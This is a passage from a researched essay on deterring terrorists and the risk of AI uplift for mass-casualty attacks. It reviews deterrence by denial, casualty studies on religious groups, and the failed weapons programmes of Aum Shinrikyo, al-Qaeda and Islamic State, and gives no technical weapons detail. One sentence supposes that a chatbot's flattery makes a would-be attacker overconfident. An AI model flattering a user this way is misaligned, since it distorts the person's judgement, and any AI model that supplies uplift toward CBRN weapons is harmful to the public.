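Trager and Zagorcheva's main case is the Moro Islamic Liberation Front (MILF), a Muslim separatist movement in the southern Philippines that had worked with al-Qaeda and its South-East Asian ally Jemaah Islamiyah. The MILF mainly wanted self-rule, in which the United States had little stake. After 2001 the United States threatened to list the MILF as a terrorist organisation and to withhold $30 million in aid from its region unless the group cut those links. In November 2002 the MILF promised to help arrest about 100 suspected al-Qaeda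 and Jemaah Islamiyah operatives, and it later gave the Philippine army intelligence about other militants. Trager and Zagorcheva admit that they can only speculate about how far the threats improved the peace talks, which had begun years earlier. They are more confident that the threats changed the MILF's choice of allies, and the timing supports that conclusion.

Trager and Zagorcheva also cite a 1996 agreement between Israel and Hezbollah, the Lebanese Shia movement. Israel had bombarded Lebanon for over two weeks without stopping Hezbollah's rockets. The two sides then agreed that Hezbollah would not attack targets inside Israel and that Israel would not attack Lebanese civilians. Fighting continued in southern Lebanon, but within limits. Trager and Zagorcheva judged the agreement generally successful, but a few months after their article appeared, Israel and Hezbollah went to war. Even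 so, ten years of partial restraint by a movement that had pioneered suicide bombing is an achievement.

One objection is that a state cannot deter an enemy it has sworn to destroy, because it cannot make that enemy a believable promise. Davis and Jenkins accept that this is a serious problem with al-Qaeda. *Fencing in Warfare* offers two answers. The state may intend to destroy the core of a movement while still bargaining with those around it, as the United States did with the MILF. Enemies already at war can also deter each other from using particular methods, as when Britain and Germany did not use chemical weapons on each other's forces in the Second World War.

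Trager and Zagorcheva acknowledge that their method fails against groups that are highly motivated and want exactly the opposite of what the state wants. Among America's enemies, they place only parts of al-Qaeda's network in this category. They warn that such a group may seem to respond to threats while it builds up for a larger strike, so quiet periods are hard to interpret. Charles Kirchofer (2017), in *Managing Non-State Threats with Cumulative Deterrence-by-Denial*, credited Israel with relative success in holding back armed groups including Hamas. Six years later, gunmen led by Hamas killed about 1,200 people in southern Israel. Hamas attacked even though it governed a territory whose population would suffer from the response, so having something to lose does not guarantee restraint.

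### Attackers who fear failure

Kroenig and Pavel's 2005 presentation listed twelve things that al-Qaeda's leaders and operatives value, and their own survival is not among them. The list begins with the chance that an attack will succeed, and it also includes personal glory, publicity, support among Muslims and the well-being of their families. Zachary Keck reproduces the list in a review of the book *Counterstrike*.

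If that is right, denial can influence people whom punishment cannot. Davis and Jenkins report that attackers who are willing to die are still reluctant to die in futile missions, and that their leaders dislike operational risk. According to Kroenig and Pavel, leaders want to avoid failure because successful attacks bring attention, money and recruits, while failed ones make a movement look weak. They describe a group linked to al-Qaeda that planned to attack an American base in Turkey in 2003 and gave up after the base improved its defences.

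Attackers who give up one target often choose another. Al-Qaeda bombed the American embassies in Kenya and Tanzania in 1998 partly because they were less well protected than embassies in the Middle East. Trager and Zagorcheva see this as a partial success for deterrence, since the attackers had to settle for targets they valued less. The argument is reasonable if the aim is to protect a particular embassy, but the bombings killed more than 200 people, most of them Africans.

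Denial should work better against CBRN attacks than against bombings because, as Kroenig and Pavel explain, a bomber who finds one building guarded can attack another, but a group that wants a CBRN weapon has to complete many difficult steps, and failure at any one may end the project. If a plan has ten steps and each has an 80 per cent chance of working, the whole plan has a chance of about 11 per cent. Cutting the chance at each step to 70 per cent brings the total below 3 per cent. Small improvements in the attacker's skill would compound in the same way, raising the chance of success.

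Denial also depends on what the attacker believes. Kroenig and Pavel recommend publicising foiled plots, because attackers respond to the odds of success they perceive. A badly informed attacker may go ahead with a hopeless plan. An attacker who thinks that God rewards the attempt will care less about the odds. But even to that attacker, a plan that ends in arrest during the preparations may seem a poor way to earn the reward.

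### Taking away the religious reasons

Davis and Jenkins break a would-be martyr's decision into four beliefs: that the act is righteous, that the future is unbearable without it, that heaven will reward it, and that loved ones will gain from it or at least not suffer too much. Weakening any of these beliefs should make volunteers harder to find. Wilner and others call this deterrence by delegitimisation. *Conceptualizing Deterrence of Terrorism in the Era of Strategic Competition* (Steve Sin, 2024) includes it among four models for deterring terrorism.

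In practice it means encouraging respected clerics to argue that suicide attacks, or the killing of bystanders, break religious law. Kroenig and Pavel advise the American government to stay out of the theological debate in public, presumably because its endorsement would discredit any cleric. They point to a letter of July 2005 in which Ayman al-Zawahiri, al-Qaeda's second-in-command, asked Abu Musab al-Zarqawi, who led its Iraqi branch, to stop killing Muslims and beheading prisoners because other Muslims were appalled. The letter is strong evidence that al-Zawahiri feared losing support, but al-Zarqawi was evidently less worried. Four months later his bombers attacked three hotels in Amman and killed about 60 people, many of them guests at a Muslim wedding.

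One version of this argument is specific to biological weapons. Schelling suggested to Kroenig that Islamist terrorists might hold back if they understood that an epidemic begun in the West would spread to the Middle East and kill Muslims there. Davis and Jenkins had earlier proposed that the United States encourage public discussion of this danger in the region, though their colleagues disagreed about the idea. An unusual strength of this threat is that nobody has to carry it out, but it works only if the attackers care about the people who would die.

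### Difficulty in place of fear

A small apocalyptic sect, or a lone actor who expects to die, could come close to having no territory, no sponsors, no wider community whose opinion matters to them, and no aims beyond the attack itself. Their cause would end with the attack, so it could not suffer afterwards. They would also reject the authority of outside clerics, whom they would see as part of a corrupt world. Nearly every threat in the literature on deterring terrorism targets something such attackers lack, though they still want the attack to succeed.

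Consider a simple model with invented numbers, in which an attacker can choose a mass-casualty attack, a conventional attack or neither. The mass-casualty attack has a 5 per cent chance of success and would be worth 100 to the attacker if it succeeded. The conventional attack has a 60 per cent chance and would be worth 20. Multiplying chance by worth gives 5 for the mass-casualty attack and 12 for the conventional one, while doing nothing is worth 0. An attacker who fears punishment subtracts 15 from the value of either attack, assuming punishment is certain.

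| Situation | Mass-casualty attack | Conventional attack | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attacker fears punishment | −10 | −3 | Neither |
| Attacker does not fear punishment | 5 | 12 | Conventional |
| No fear; mass-casualty chance rises to 10% | 10 | 12 | Conventional |
| No fear; mass-casualty chance rises to 13% | 13 | 12 | Mass-casualty |
| Fear; mass-casualty chance rises to 13% | −2 | −3 | Neither |
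| No fear; guards cut conventional chance to 20% | 5 | 4 | Mass-casualty |

Fear of punishment stops both attacks. Without that fear, the attacker still rejects the mass-casualty plan until its chance of success passes 12 per cent, because it will probably fail and an easier attack is available. Raising the chance from 5 to 10 per cent doesn't change the decision, but raising it another three points does. The attacker is comparing the two plans, so a tool that helped equally with both might not change the choice. The last row shows that protecting ordinary targets saves lives but also makes the mass-casualty plan look better by comparison. A government that protects those targets without also obstructing mass-casualty attacks may therefore lead a few attackers to attempt one.

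The model leaves out that the mass-casualty plan would take months, cost money and give the police many more chances to intervene, all of which make it less attractive. It also ignores that some attackers would prefer a small chance of a spectacular attack to a good chance of an ordinary one, while others would hate to fail. Someone acting on a sacred value may not weigh outcomes like this at all. The model also assumes that the attacker estimates the odds correctly. A beginner made overconfident by a chatbot's flattery might put the chance of success at 30 per cent when it is close to zero, and would then abandon a conventional attack that might have killed people for one that would almost certainly fail.

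Even so, the undeterrable attacker is a special case in the model. Suppose a new tool raises the chance of the mass-casualty plan succeeding to 20 per cent. For the attacker who fears punishment, the plan is now worth 5 after subtracting the penalty of 15, so it has become attractive. The government can deter this attacker again by raising the penalty above 20. But a heavier penalty has no effect on an attacker who does not care about punishment. Only the plan's difficulty was holding that person back, so the only remedy is to make the plan harder again. AI that makes such weapons easier to build would therefore matter more in the hands of people who accept death than in the hands of others.

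The conclusion depends on the assumption that the attacker values mass casualties five times as much as a conventional attack. If both were worth 20, the attacker would prefer the mass-casualty plan only if it had a better than 60 per cent chance of success.

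## Do religious groups want mass casualties more than others do?

For years most specialists thought that hardly any terrorists placed a high value on mass casualties. In 1975 Brian Jenkins of the RAND Corporation summed up this view: "terrorists want a lot of people watching, not a lot of people dead." Jenkins (1976) argued in *Terrorism and the Nuclear Safeguards Issue* that mass casualties did not serve terrorists' goals and could alienate the population, so he expected nuclear hoaxes and minor incidents rather than a bomb. In 1985 he still thought large-scale killing would not suit most terrorist groups (Los Angeles Times, 1985).

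The attacks of the following decades changed Jenkins's mind. He later wrote that terrorists now wanted "a lot of people watching and a lot of people dead". *CBRN Terrorism* links this revision to a wider expectation that attacks with unconventional weapons were inevitable and imminent. Because terrorists in the revised version still want an audience, they may worry about disgusting it, a concern that someone who kills only for God may not share.

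### The case that religion removes restraint

Bruce Hoffman argued in a 1995 article, *Holy Terror*, that killing on a large scale can seem both justified and necessary to religious terrorists. Secular terrorists, he wrote, try to win over a population, so they have to consider what it will tolerate. Religious terrorists may see violence as a duty to God and carry it out for no audience but themselves. They may also count everyone outside the faith as an enemy, and they often want to replace the existing order rather than improve their place in it.

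The political scientist David Rapoport divided modern terrorism into four overlapping waves: anarchist from the 1880s, anti-colonial from the 1920s, New Left from the 1960s and religious from 1979, the year of the Iranian revolution. His scheme describes when religious terrorism became common, but not whether religion makes terrorists deadlier.

The sociologist Mark Juergensmeyer interviewed violent activists from several religious traditions for *Terror in the Mind of God* (2000). Many saw a local conflict as part of a "cosmic war" between good and evil. People who see a conflict this way regard compromise as betrayal and the enemy as demonic, and they can bear losing for a lifetime because they believe God will win in the end. Juergensmeyer thought people were most likely to adopt this view when their identity and dignity were at stake, when defeat was unthinkable and when they could not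 win by ordinary means. He argued that religion often intensifies a conflict that began over something else.

All three scholars relied mainly on case histories and on what militants said. Testing their claim requires a comparison between religious and secular groups.

### What the casualty figures show

In *Is Religious Terrorism More Dangerous?*, Dawson (2024) reviewed about two decades of such comparisons and found strong evidence that religious terrorism is deadlier. In one set of records covering 1968 to 2005, religious groups caused more casualties per attack than left-wing, right-wing or nationalist groups. Ido Levy, using data from 1970 to 2017, found jihadist groups between 41 and 77 per cent more lethal than others, after controlling for factors such as a group's age, allies and use of suicide bombing. If the average attack by another group killed ten people, a comparable jihadist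 attack would kill 14 to 18. That difference is important, but it does not come close to showing that these groups want to kill thousands.

A few extreme events also raise averages considerably. *Ideology Isn't Everything* (Klein, 2016) examined 4,694 attacks between 1998 and 2005. Almost half caused no casualties, and 81 per cent caused five or fewer. The mean was 9.7 casualties per attack, but it falls to 7.4 without the September 11 attacks and the 1998 embassy bombings. Al-Qaeda therefore caused nearly a quarter of all the casualties on two days. Levy and Alon Burstein checked whether September 11 explained their own results and found that it did not.

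*The Nature of the Beast* (Asal and Rethemeyer, 2008) tried to separate religion from other influences on how many people terrorist organisations kill. It compared the ideology, size, age, alliances, state sponsorship and control of territory of 395 organisations active between 1998 and 2005, allowing for the wealth and political system of the host country. Religious organisations killed more people, and so did organisations that were large, well connected or in control of territory. Age, sponsorship and the host country made no clear difference. *Dilettantes, Ideologues, and the Weak* (Asal and Rethemeyer, 2008) examined whether organisations killed anyone at all, and found that leftist, anarchist and environmentalist groups were far less likely to do so than religious groups.

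An organisation's total number of victims is a poor guide to what it wants, because the total also depends on how often it attacks. Clauset and Gleditsch (2009), in *The developmental dynamics of terrorist organizations*, studied attacks from 1968 to 2008 and found that large, experienced organisations kill more people than small ones because they attack more often, though their attacks are no deadlier. Rivalry can also lead groups to kill more people. Asal, Phillips and Rethemeyer found in *Friends, Enemies, and Rivals* that groups with more competitors killed more, perhaps because bloodshed helps a group stand out.

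A group's choice of targets is more direct evidence of its intent. Brittnee Carter studied more than 2,500 attacks by nearly 140 groups and, as Dawson reports, found that religious motivation roughly quadrupled the odds of an attack on civilians. This supports Hoffman's view, though a group may choose civilian targets because they are easy to reach, not only because it wants many deaths.

### Differences among religious groups

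The political scientist James Piazza thought "religious" was too broad a category, and in *Is Islamist Terrorism More Dangerous?* (2009) he divided Islamist groups into two kinds. Strategic groups, such as Hamas, have limited aims like winning territory or overthrowing a government, and behave much like secular liberation movements. Universal or abstract groups, in his study the al-Qaeda affiliates, want to remake the world and have no demand that any one government could meet. Piazza compared attacks worldwide between 1998 and 2005, then looked closely at Iraq after the American invasion. Only the al-Qaeda affiliates were deadlier than other terrorists. In Iraq they carried out a third of Islamist attacks but caused 96 per cent of the casualties from such attacks.

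Both kinds of group were Islamist, so Islamism alone cannot explain the gap. Religion is still part of the explanation, because the ambition to remake the world was itself religious. But Piazza's division suggests that what a group aims to do matters more than whether its aims are religious.

Klein reanalysed Piazza's data and proposed a simpler explanation. Every group needs recruits, and a group that kills carelessly among the people it recruits from will lose recruits. Attacks abroad do not carry this risk. He found that cross-border attacks caused more casualties than domestic ones, whether or not the attackers were Islamist.

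Klein's explanation fits September 11 better than it fits Iraq, where al-Qaeda's branch killed mostly inside the country. But the branch recruited Sunni Muslims, and many of its victims were Shia. A group's constituency is the people whose support it needs, and a national border only roughly marks who they are. With that correction, Piazza and Klein largely agree that groups kill most freely when they do not need the goodwill of the people they attack.

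Two findings are evidence against this. Peter Henne compared suicide attacks between 1980 and 2006 and found that religious groups were deadlier than nationalist and leftist ones, whether the religious groups' aims were local or universal. But his data, like Pape's, cover only suicide attacks, so they cannot show which groups are deadlier overall. Stronger evidence comes from Carter and colleagues, who found that Christian fundamentalist groups caused casualties at more than three times the rate of other groups, a bigger difference than they found for Islamists. Dawson points out that few Christian groups attack across borders, so Klein's theory cannot explain their high casualty rate. Carter's result may depend on a few groups fighting brutal civil wars, such as the Lord's Resistance Army, which began in Uganda.

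Problems with classification and data are common in this research. Dawson notes that it is often unclear why a database classes a group as religious, and that Hamas and Hezbollah are each both religious and nationalist. Researchers also depend on Western news reports, which recorded nearly every death in Iraq but few in the Democratic Republic of Congo. Data going back to the African wars of the 1960s would include many more killings by secular nationalists and leftists. There is good evidence that religious groups have been deadlier on average in recent decades, but much weaker evidence that religion itself is the reason.

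### Who seeks CBRN weapons

Casualty figures mostly reflect attacks with guns and bombs. Whether a group seeks CBRN weapons might be a more direct test of its interest in mass killing, but studies disagree on whether religious groups seek them more than others do.

*Connections Can Be Toxic* (Asal, Ackerman and Rethemeyer, 2012) compared terrorist organisations around the world and found no significant relationship between religious ideology and the pursuit of such weapons. Organisations with allies were more likely to pursue them, as were those based in authoritarian countries with strong links to the world economy. According to START's *New study shows alliances and not religious ideology are key to forecasting*, large organisations were also more likely to try, and inexperienced ones less likely. Most of these factors concern opportunity. A large group with allies can consider a project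 that a weaker group would not attempt, even if the weaker group wants the weapon more.

McCann (2021), in *Islamic extremism and CBRN terrorism*, reached the opposite conclusion with a different dataset. McCann found that being an individual rather than a group and having an Islamist ideology were among the strongest predictors of pursuing CBRN weapons. The two studies cover different years and differ in whether they include lone actors. Neither settles the question, because so few organisations have ever tried to obtain these weapons that a handful of cases can change the result. Failing to find a significant relationship in such sparse data is not evidence that none exists.

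The fullest public count of cases is the POICN database (Profiles of Incidents involving CBRN and Non-state actors). *Pick Your POICN* (Binder and Ackerman, 2019) introduced it with 517 events from 1990 to 2017. START, the University of Maryland consortium that runs it, has since moved it online as part of the *Violent Non-State Actor CBRN Data Portal*. *Foundational Datasets* (Binder, 2025) reports 593 events up to 2024, including abandoned and foiled plots.

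| Motive | All events | Attacks and attempted attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Islamist | 199 | 70 |
| Ethnonationalist | 126 | 56 |
| Cult | 44 | 27 |
| Criminal, possibly ideological | 43 | 12 |
| Left-wing | 41 | 28 |
| Right-wing | 22 | 2 |
| Anti-abortion | 22 | 22 |
| Other, including animal rights, environmental and Sikh | 36 | 22 |
| Unknown | 60 | 45 |
| Total | 593 | 284 |

Religious actors, counted as Islamists, cults and Sikh militants, account for 46 per cent of the events with a known motive. Many anti-abortion militants also give Christian reasons, and counting the anti-abortion cases as religious brings the share to 50 per cent.

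We cannot tell from these counts whether religious groups are especially drawn to such weapons because, like Pape's list of suicide attacks, the counts have no comparison group. Also, not every CBRN event is an attempt at mass murder. By Binder's count, at least 43 per cent of the attacks took place during an active insurgency, where fighters often used chemicals as just another battlefield weapon. Some plotters were not committed to using CBRN weapons. Of 32 plots that the plotters themselves abandoned, at least 12 led to plots with conventional weapons.

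*Breaking taboos* is more helpful because it looks at behaviour instead of labels. It covers 140 insurgent groups between 1998 and 2012, and finds that those which attacked cultural sites were more likely to pursue and use CBRN weapons. Attacking a shrine shows that a group is willing to horrify many people, so a willingness to break one taboo may be a better warning sign than the group's professed faith.

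### Followers, territory and religious law

Most religious militants answer to people as well as to God, contrary to what Hoffman's argument suggests. They need recruits, money and places to hide, and they can lose all three if they commit a massacre. Supporters abroad can also restrain them. Piazza and Gary LaFree analysed about 80,000 attacks between 1970 and 2016 and, as HSToday reports, found that Islamist groups with links to a diaspora tended to carry out less deadly attacks. One likely reason is that Muslims living in the West suffer the backlash when jihadists kill Westerners. But for other religious groups, links to a diaspora were associated with deadlier attacks, perhaps because the diaspora supplied resources.

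Asal and Rethemeyer found that organisations with territory killed more people, probably because land lets them train, collect taxes and build weapons. Deterrence scholars stress that territory also gives a group something to lose, but the Islamic State, for example, governed millions of people and still used chemical weapons, mostly against soldiers and militias who were trying to destroy it.

Religious law restrains only people who think it binds them, and militants argue about what it permits. According to Dawson, jihadists who defend killing civilians commonly argue that Western governments have killed Muslim civilians, so Muslims may respond in kind, and that citizens of democracies support those governments, so they are not innocent. They also argue that Muslims who side with the enemy have given up the protection that Islam gives fellow believers.

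In May 2003 the militant Saudi cleric Nasir al-Fahd extended this reasoning in a fatwa, or religious ruling. According to CTC at West Point, it approved using weapons of mass destruction against large numbers of American civilians. Al-Fahd argued that Muslims could respond in kind because, he claimed, the United States had killed millions of them. He also cited accounts of early Muslim armies using catapults in sieges even though they might kill women and children. He concluded that believers could use more destructive weapons if lesser ones could not defeat the enemy.

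The fatwa shows how far a determined cleric can stretch the rules. It also suggests that some of its readers cared about those rules, since people who feel no restraint do not need a legal treatise. Michael Scheuer, who once ran the CIA's unit on bin Ladin, said in 2004 that bin Ladin had sought such a ruling after other Muslims criticised him for killing so many people on September 11 without proper warning. On this account, the criticism led bin Ladin to seek religious permission but did not change his aims.

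Other jihadist thinkers rejected mass killing. Abu Muhammad al-Maqdisi criticised his former pupil al-Zarqawi's indiscriminate attacks in Iraq. The most damaging critic was Sayyid Imam al-Sharif, a former leader of Egyptian Islamic Jihad whose books al-Qaeda had used to train recruits. In 2007 he published a long work that forbade killing people for their nationality and condemned the September 11 attacks as a betrayal of the countries that had given the hijackers visas. Al-Zawahiri replied the next year with a book of about 200 pages that drew on al-Fahd's ruling.

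It is hard to know how sincere some of these statements were. Al-Sharif was writing in an Egyptian prison. Al-Fahd renounced his militant rulings on Saudi television months after his arrest, and later disowned the renunciation. But al-Zawahiri's effort to answer al-Sharif is good evidence that he thought the criticism could reduce support for al-Qaeda. Such criticism probably has more influence on possible recruits and donors than on people already committed to an attack.

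### Secular attackers who want mass death

People can want death on a huge scale without religious motives. One of the most extreme plans on record came from two students in Chicago in 1972, whose reasons were ecological. They called their group R.I.S.E. and wanted to kill most of humanity with disease, then repopulate the world with a chosen few who would live in harmony with nature. They came nowhere near succeeding, and recruits who had second thoughts went to the police.

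Accelerationists want to speed up the collapse of society, usually so that a white state can replace it. Many are neo-Nazis who regard ordinary politics as useless and praise mass murderers as "saints". The man who killed 51 people at two mosques in Christchurch, New Zealand, in 2019 wrote approvingly of accelerationism. The movement has little or no religious content, but it has its own version of cosmic war, with an evil enemy, a final battle and a purified world. Its talk of collapse has rarely led to CBRN attacks, however. Right-wing actors of all kinds account for 22 events in the POICN data, and only two were attacks or attempts.

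In 2025 the FBI began using the term "nihilistic violent extremists" for people who commit crimes out of hatred for society in general and want to bring about its collapse through chaos. Unlike most accelerationists, they may have no plan for what comes next. Some belong to online networks that push children into self-harm. Others borrow ideas from an occult movement called the Order of Nine Angles, so even this category is not wholly secular.

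The closest recent case to an attacker who wanted human extinction is Guy Edward Bartkus, a 25-year-old who bombed a fertility clinic in Palm Springs, California, on 17 May 2025. Bartkus died and four other people were injured. The clinic had no patients that day. In writings and recordings, he objected that nobody consents to being born. Federal investigators described his views as anti-natalist, meaning that he thought it wrong to create new people, and pro-mortalist, meaning that he thought death better than life. A close friend had died a few weeks earlier, and he appears to have wanted to die too. His philosophy may have given that wish a public meaning, much as Lankford argues of some religious bombers.

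Bartkus's beliefs implied that everyone would be better off dead, but he tried to destroy a clinic. People's ideal outcomes are therefore a poor guide to what they will try to do. Most anti-natalists, including the philosopher David Benatar, who has done the most to make the view known, do not support killing anyone.

Binder reports that 12 individuals in START's records, which go back to 1932, each killed at least five people with CBRN materials, for a total of 203 deaths. All 12 had criminal rather than ideological motives.

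### Better predictors than religion

Many scholars think apocalyptic belief is the dangerous element in religious terrorism, because it can make mass death seem part of a divine plan. This explanation is plausible and also covers secular accelerationists. But none of the statistical studies measures apocalyptic belief directly, so the evidence for this explanation comes from a small number of well-known groups.

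Apocalyptic belief is also too common to be a useful warning by itself. Jehovah's Witnesses expect the present world to end but refuse to fight in wars. In 1997, 39 members of Heaven's Gate, an isolated American sect that expected the Earth to be "recycled", killed themselves and nobody else. Dangerous groups differ in also believing that they must kill outsiders to bring about the new age or to save people from something worse.

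Isolation makes it easier to act on such a belief. Members who have cut themselves off from family, neighbours and other believers hear few objections, and a leader can make more extreme demands without anyone leaving. This is consistent with the finding that groups with allies are more likely to seek CBRN weapons, because the allies in that study are other militant organisations. A group can be on good terms with them and still have no contact with anyone who thinks mass murder is wrong.

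Of the three features, the lack of a constituency has the best statistical support, because Piazza's and Klein's results both point to it. A constituency mainly discourages attacks that would harm its own members, which helps explain why al-Qaeda could still want mass casualties even though it had supporters to please. A constituency should therefore discourage a weapon that spreads unpredictably, such as an infectious disease, more than a bomb in a foreign city. An attacker who belongs to no community, or despises all of them, has no such reason to hold back.

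These features are more informative than religion, but they also tend to make a group weak. A movement with few allies and no public support has trouble finding money, specialists and safe places to work. This resembles the negative correlation between motive and ability that Amodei describes in individuals. Aum Shinrikyo was the main exception, because it had wealth and trained scientists despite living largely apart from Japanese society.

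## What kept earlier groups from killing on a larger scale?

Aum Shinrikyo had a leader who expected the end of the world, devoted followers, a lot of money and trained scientists, but its attack on the Tokyo subway killed 14 people. Al-Qaeda and the Islamic State also tried to obtain CBRN weapons and had no more success. None of these groups killed as many people with chemical or biological agents as Omar Mateen killed with guns in Orlando. According to Premise 3, they did not kill more because they lacked the ability, but "ability" covers several things, and advice from an AI system could supply only some of them.

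### A commune that wanted voters to stay at home

In the early 1980s, followers of the Indian guru Bhagwan Shree Rajneesh built a commune in rural Oregon, took over the nearest small town and set out to win control of the county. In 1984 some of the commune's leaders, headed by Rajneesh's secretary Ma Anand Sheela, deliberately gave food poisoning to customers of ten local restaurants. They were rehearsing a plan to make so many residents ill on election day that their own candidates would win. CHDS, a homeland security centre at the US Naval Postgraduate School, records at least 751 cases in a county that usually reported fewer than five a year. Nobody died, though the Federation of American Scientists' *The Birth of Bioterrorism* reports that 45 of them needed hospital treatment.

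The Rajneeshees are poor evidence for premise 3, though they are often listed among the failures of bioterrorism. They wanted to make voters sick, and their rehearsal did make people sick. Faust, in *The History of the Rajneesh Cult*, calls their wider plot to seize the county "amateurish", but they hid their role in the poisoning for about a year. Health officials considered deliberate poisoning and thought it unlikely. The group's role came out only when the FBI investigated the commune for other crimes, after its leaders had fallen out.

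### Aum Shinrikyo

Shoko Asahara, a partially blind yoga teacher, founded Aum in 1984. He mixed Buddhist and Hindu teachings with Christian prophecy, predicted a war that only true believers would survive, and taught that killing people who opposed Aum could benefit their souls. In November 1989 his followers murdered Tsutsumi Sakamoto, a lawyer who was helping people leave the group, along with his wife and baby son. Three months later Asahara and 24 followers stood for parliament, and all lost. Ian Reader, a scholar of Japanese religion, thinks an important reason Aum turned to mass violence was that it didn't attract the following Asahara wanted (Reader 2012, in *Globally Aum*).

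Estimates of Aum's size depend on who counts as a member. The US Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations' *Global Proliferation of Weapons of Mass Destruction* (1995) gives 40,000 to 60,000 members worldwide, most of them in Russia, and more than $1 billion in assets. ICT, an Israeli counter-terrorism institute, gives about 10,000 members in Japan and assets of between $300 million and $1 billion. Only a few thousand had left home to live in Aum's communes. The money came from members' savings, businesses that members staffed, fraud and extortion. Even $300 million would have paid for a large laboratory many times over.

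Asahara filled his inner circle with graduates of Japan's best universities and had the scientists among them make chemical and biological weapons. Reader notes that Aum tried to attack the public with nearly everything it managed to make, so it did not lack the will. Its biological attacks killed nobody. In June 1994 it released a nerve agent in Matsumoto to try to kill judges who were about to rule on a land dispute, and on 20 March 1995 it attacked the Tokyo subway.

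Published death tolls for the Tokyo attack range from 12, in many early accounts, to 14. Thirteen victims had died by the end of 1996, according to The Japan Times (2020), and the fourteenth, Sachiko Asakawa, died in March 2020 after 25 years with severe brain damage. The Public Security Intelligence Agency's *25 Years After the Tokyo Subway Sarin Gas Attacks* gives 13 dead and more than 5,800 injured. Its injury figure is the number of people who received government compensation. Recent news reports, such as Jiji Press' *Tokyo Sarin Attack Victims Remembered on 31st Anniversary*, give 14 dead and more than 6,000 injured.

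The Matsumoto figures differ too. The agency, using trial records, counts 8 dead and 140 injured, while the World Religions and Spirituality Project's *Aum Shinrikyō Timeline* gives seven dead and over 500 injured. The eighth victim never recovered and died in 2008. On the latest counts, the two attacks killed 22 people. ABC News' *30 years after deadly Tokyo subway gassing* gives a total of 27 deaths for all of Aum's crimes.

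### Why the police were slow

More than five years passed between the Sakamoto murders and the Tokyo attack. The killers had left an Aum badge in the Sakamoto family's home, but the police made no arrests. In April 1994, lawyers who represented Aum's victims warned the police that Asahara was talking about nerve gas in his sermons. After the Matsumoto attack two months later, detectives first suspected a local man whose wife was among the victims. By the end of the year, tests had found traces of a nerve agent in soil near Aum's main compound, and newspapers were linking the group to Matsumoto.

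Aum's legal status as a religion protected it. Critics told the Los Angeles Times (1995) that Japanese authorities hesitated to prosecute sects for fear of seeming to violate religious freedom, which the post-war constitution guarantees. Regional police forces also shared information badly, and the Kobe earthquake of January 1995 diverted them. The Senate investigators reported that Aum had also infiltrated the police and the military. Foreign agencies were no better informed, and a senior American law enforcement official said of Aum, "they weren't on our radar screen."

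The police eventually planned to raid Aum's premises, and its leaders found out. They appear to have attacked the subway to try to prevent the raids, so the group's deadliest attack was hurried. Two days later, police entered the compound near Mount Fuji where Aum had made its chemical weapons.

### What went wrong inside Aum

*Aum Shinrikyo* (Yuki, Hough and colleagues, 2011) is the fullest account of the group's weapons programme. Richard Danzig, a former US Navy Secretary, led the research for the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank. His team interviewed and wrote to former leaders of the group, some of them on death row. Prisoners have reasons to slant what they say, but few other terrorist weapons programmes have had so many participants willing to describe how their efforts failed.

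Many of the failures were ordinary management failures. Asahara's lieutenants exaggerated their progress to please him, according to CNAS's *Cult Demonstrates Chemical Terrorism Threat* (2011). They also kept the work within a small circle, so senior figures did routine jobs such as driving trucks. This helped protect the secret but meant hardly anyone could check the work. The man in charge of biology had trained as a scientist in a neighbouring specialism, which makes him close to the person Amodei worries about, someone with a science degree in the wrong field.

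The CNAS researchers called the Japanese police's pursuit of Aum "remarkably lax", but found that occasional police action badly disrupted the group's weapons work and that Aum shelved its programmes several times for fear of discovery. "Paranoia is an important disruptive factor," Danzig said when the report came out. The limited policing therefore had more effect than the police realised at the time, because Aum's members imagined more of it than there was.

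Asahara nevertheless kept returning to these weapons after each failure. Bleek, in *CNS Issue Brief*, a study of Aum's biological programme, concludes that the lack of consequences for earlier crimes emboldened the group. Prompt arrests for the three Sakamoto murders would have punished the killers and also denied Aum the years it had to practise.

### Al-Qaeda and the Islamic State

Al-Qaeda had less money than Aum and far fewer scientists. Bin Ladin wanted a nuclear bomb, and before September 2001 he met Sultan Bashiruddin Mahmood, a sympathetic Pakistani nuclear scientist who had lost his government post over his militant views. The meeting did not lead to a bomb, and the nuclear material al-Qaeda boasted of was probably radioactive waste. The group also set Yazid Sufaat, a Malaysian recruit with a degree in biology, to work in a small laboratory near Kandahar in 2001. The American-led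 invasion of Afghanistan that autumn ended the project within months.

Al-Qaeda's branch in Iraq added a toxic industrial chemical to a series of bombs in 2006 and 2007. Charles Faddis, who ran the CIA's operations against the bombers, said that the blasts were killing people but the chemical was not. American forces killed or captured many of those responsible.

The Islamic State, which grew out of that branch, had advantages that neither Aum nor bin Ladin had. At its height it ruled and taxed more people than live in New York City, commanded about 30,000 fighters and drew about 40,000 recruits from abroad. It used crude chemical weapons dozens of times. Between 2015 and 2017 it also made a type of chemical agent used in the First World War, though its version was of lower quality than those armies had used.

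Holding territory also made the Islamic State a target. In January 2015 an American air strike killed Abu Malik, a chemical weapons engineer who had worked for Saddam Hussein's government before joining the jihadists. The group had few people with his skills and kept losing them under bombardment, so it was harder for the group to replace them than it would have been for a state at peace.

Smaller plots usually ended earlier. An al-Qaeda-linked militant in Britain in 2003, an Islamic State supporter in Cologne in 2018 and a doctor in the Indian state of Gujarat in 2025 all tried to obtain a poison made from plants, but none used it. These are only the plotters the police caught, so their cases can't be used to estimate how many others gave up unnoticed.

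### The insider

In the autumn of 2001, someone mailed anthrax to American journalists and senators, killing five people. The letters contained the words "Death to America" and "Allah is great", and because they arrived weeks after September 11, they looked like the work of jihadists. The FBI eventually concluded that Bruce Ivins, a biological weapons researcher in a US government laboratory, had sent them all. Ivins killed himself in 2008 before prosecutors could charge him, and a scientific panel that reviewed the case in 2011 found that the laboratory evidence alone was not enough to establish where the anthrax came from.

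If the FBI is right, Ivins had almost everything the terrorist groups lacked: decades of practice, a secure laboratory, lawful access to dangerous material and a legitimate reason to be there. He also needed no accomplice who might inform on him. He still killed about as many people as a typical mass shooter, but he may not have been trying to kill many, because the letters warned the people who opened them. The case is therefore better evidence that the people with the greatest ability already work inside government programmes, where screening staff matters more than restricting information, than that biological weapons are inherently ineffective.

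### Knowledge that does not travel well

Scientists in both Aum and the Islamic State could read the open literature, but Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley, who studies biological weapons at George Mason University, explains why reading was not enough. Her 2014 book, *Barriers to bioweapons*, draws on archives and interviews with former American and Soviet weapons scientists. She found that developing biological weapons was slow and expensive and rarely produced what its sponsors expected, however much they spent. Living organisms are sensitive to handling and behave unpredictably, so the work depends heavily on specialised knowledge. She considers the lack of that knowledge the greatest barrier.

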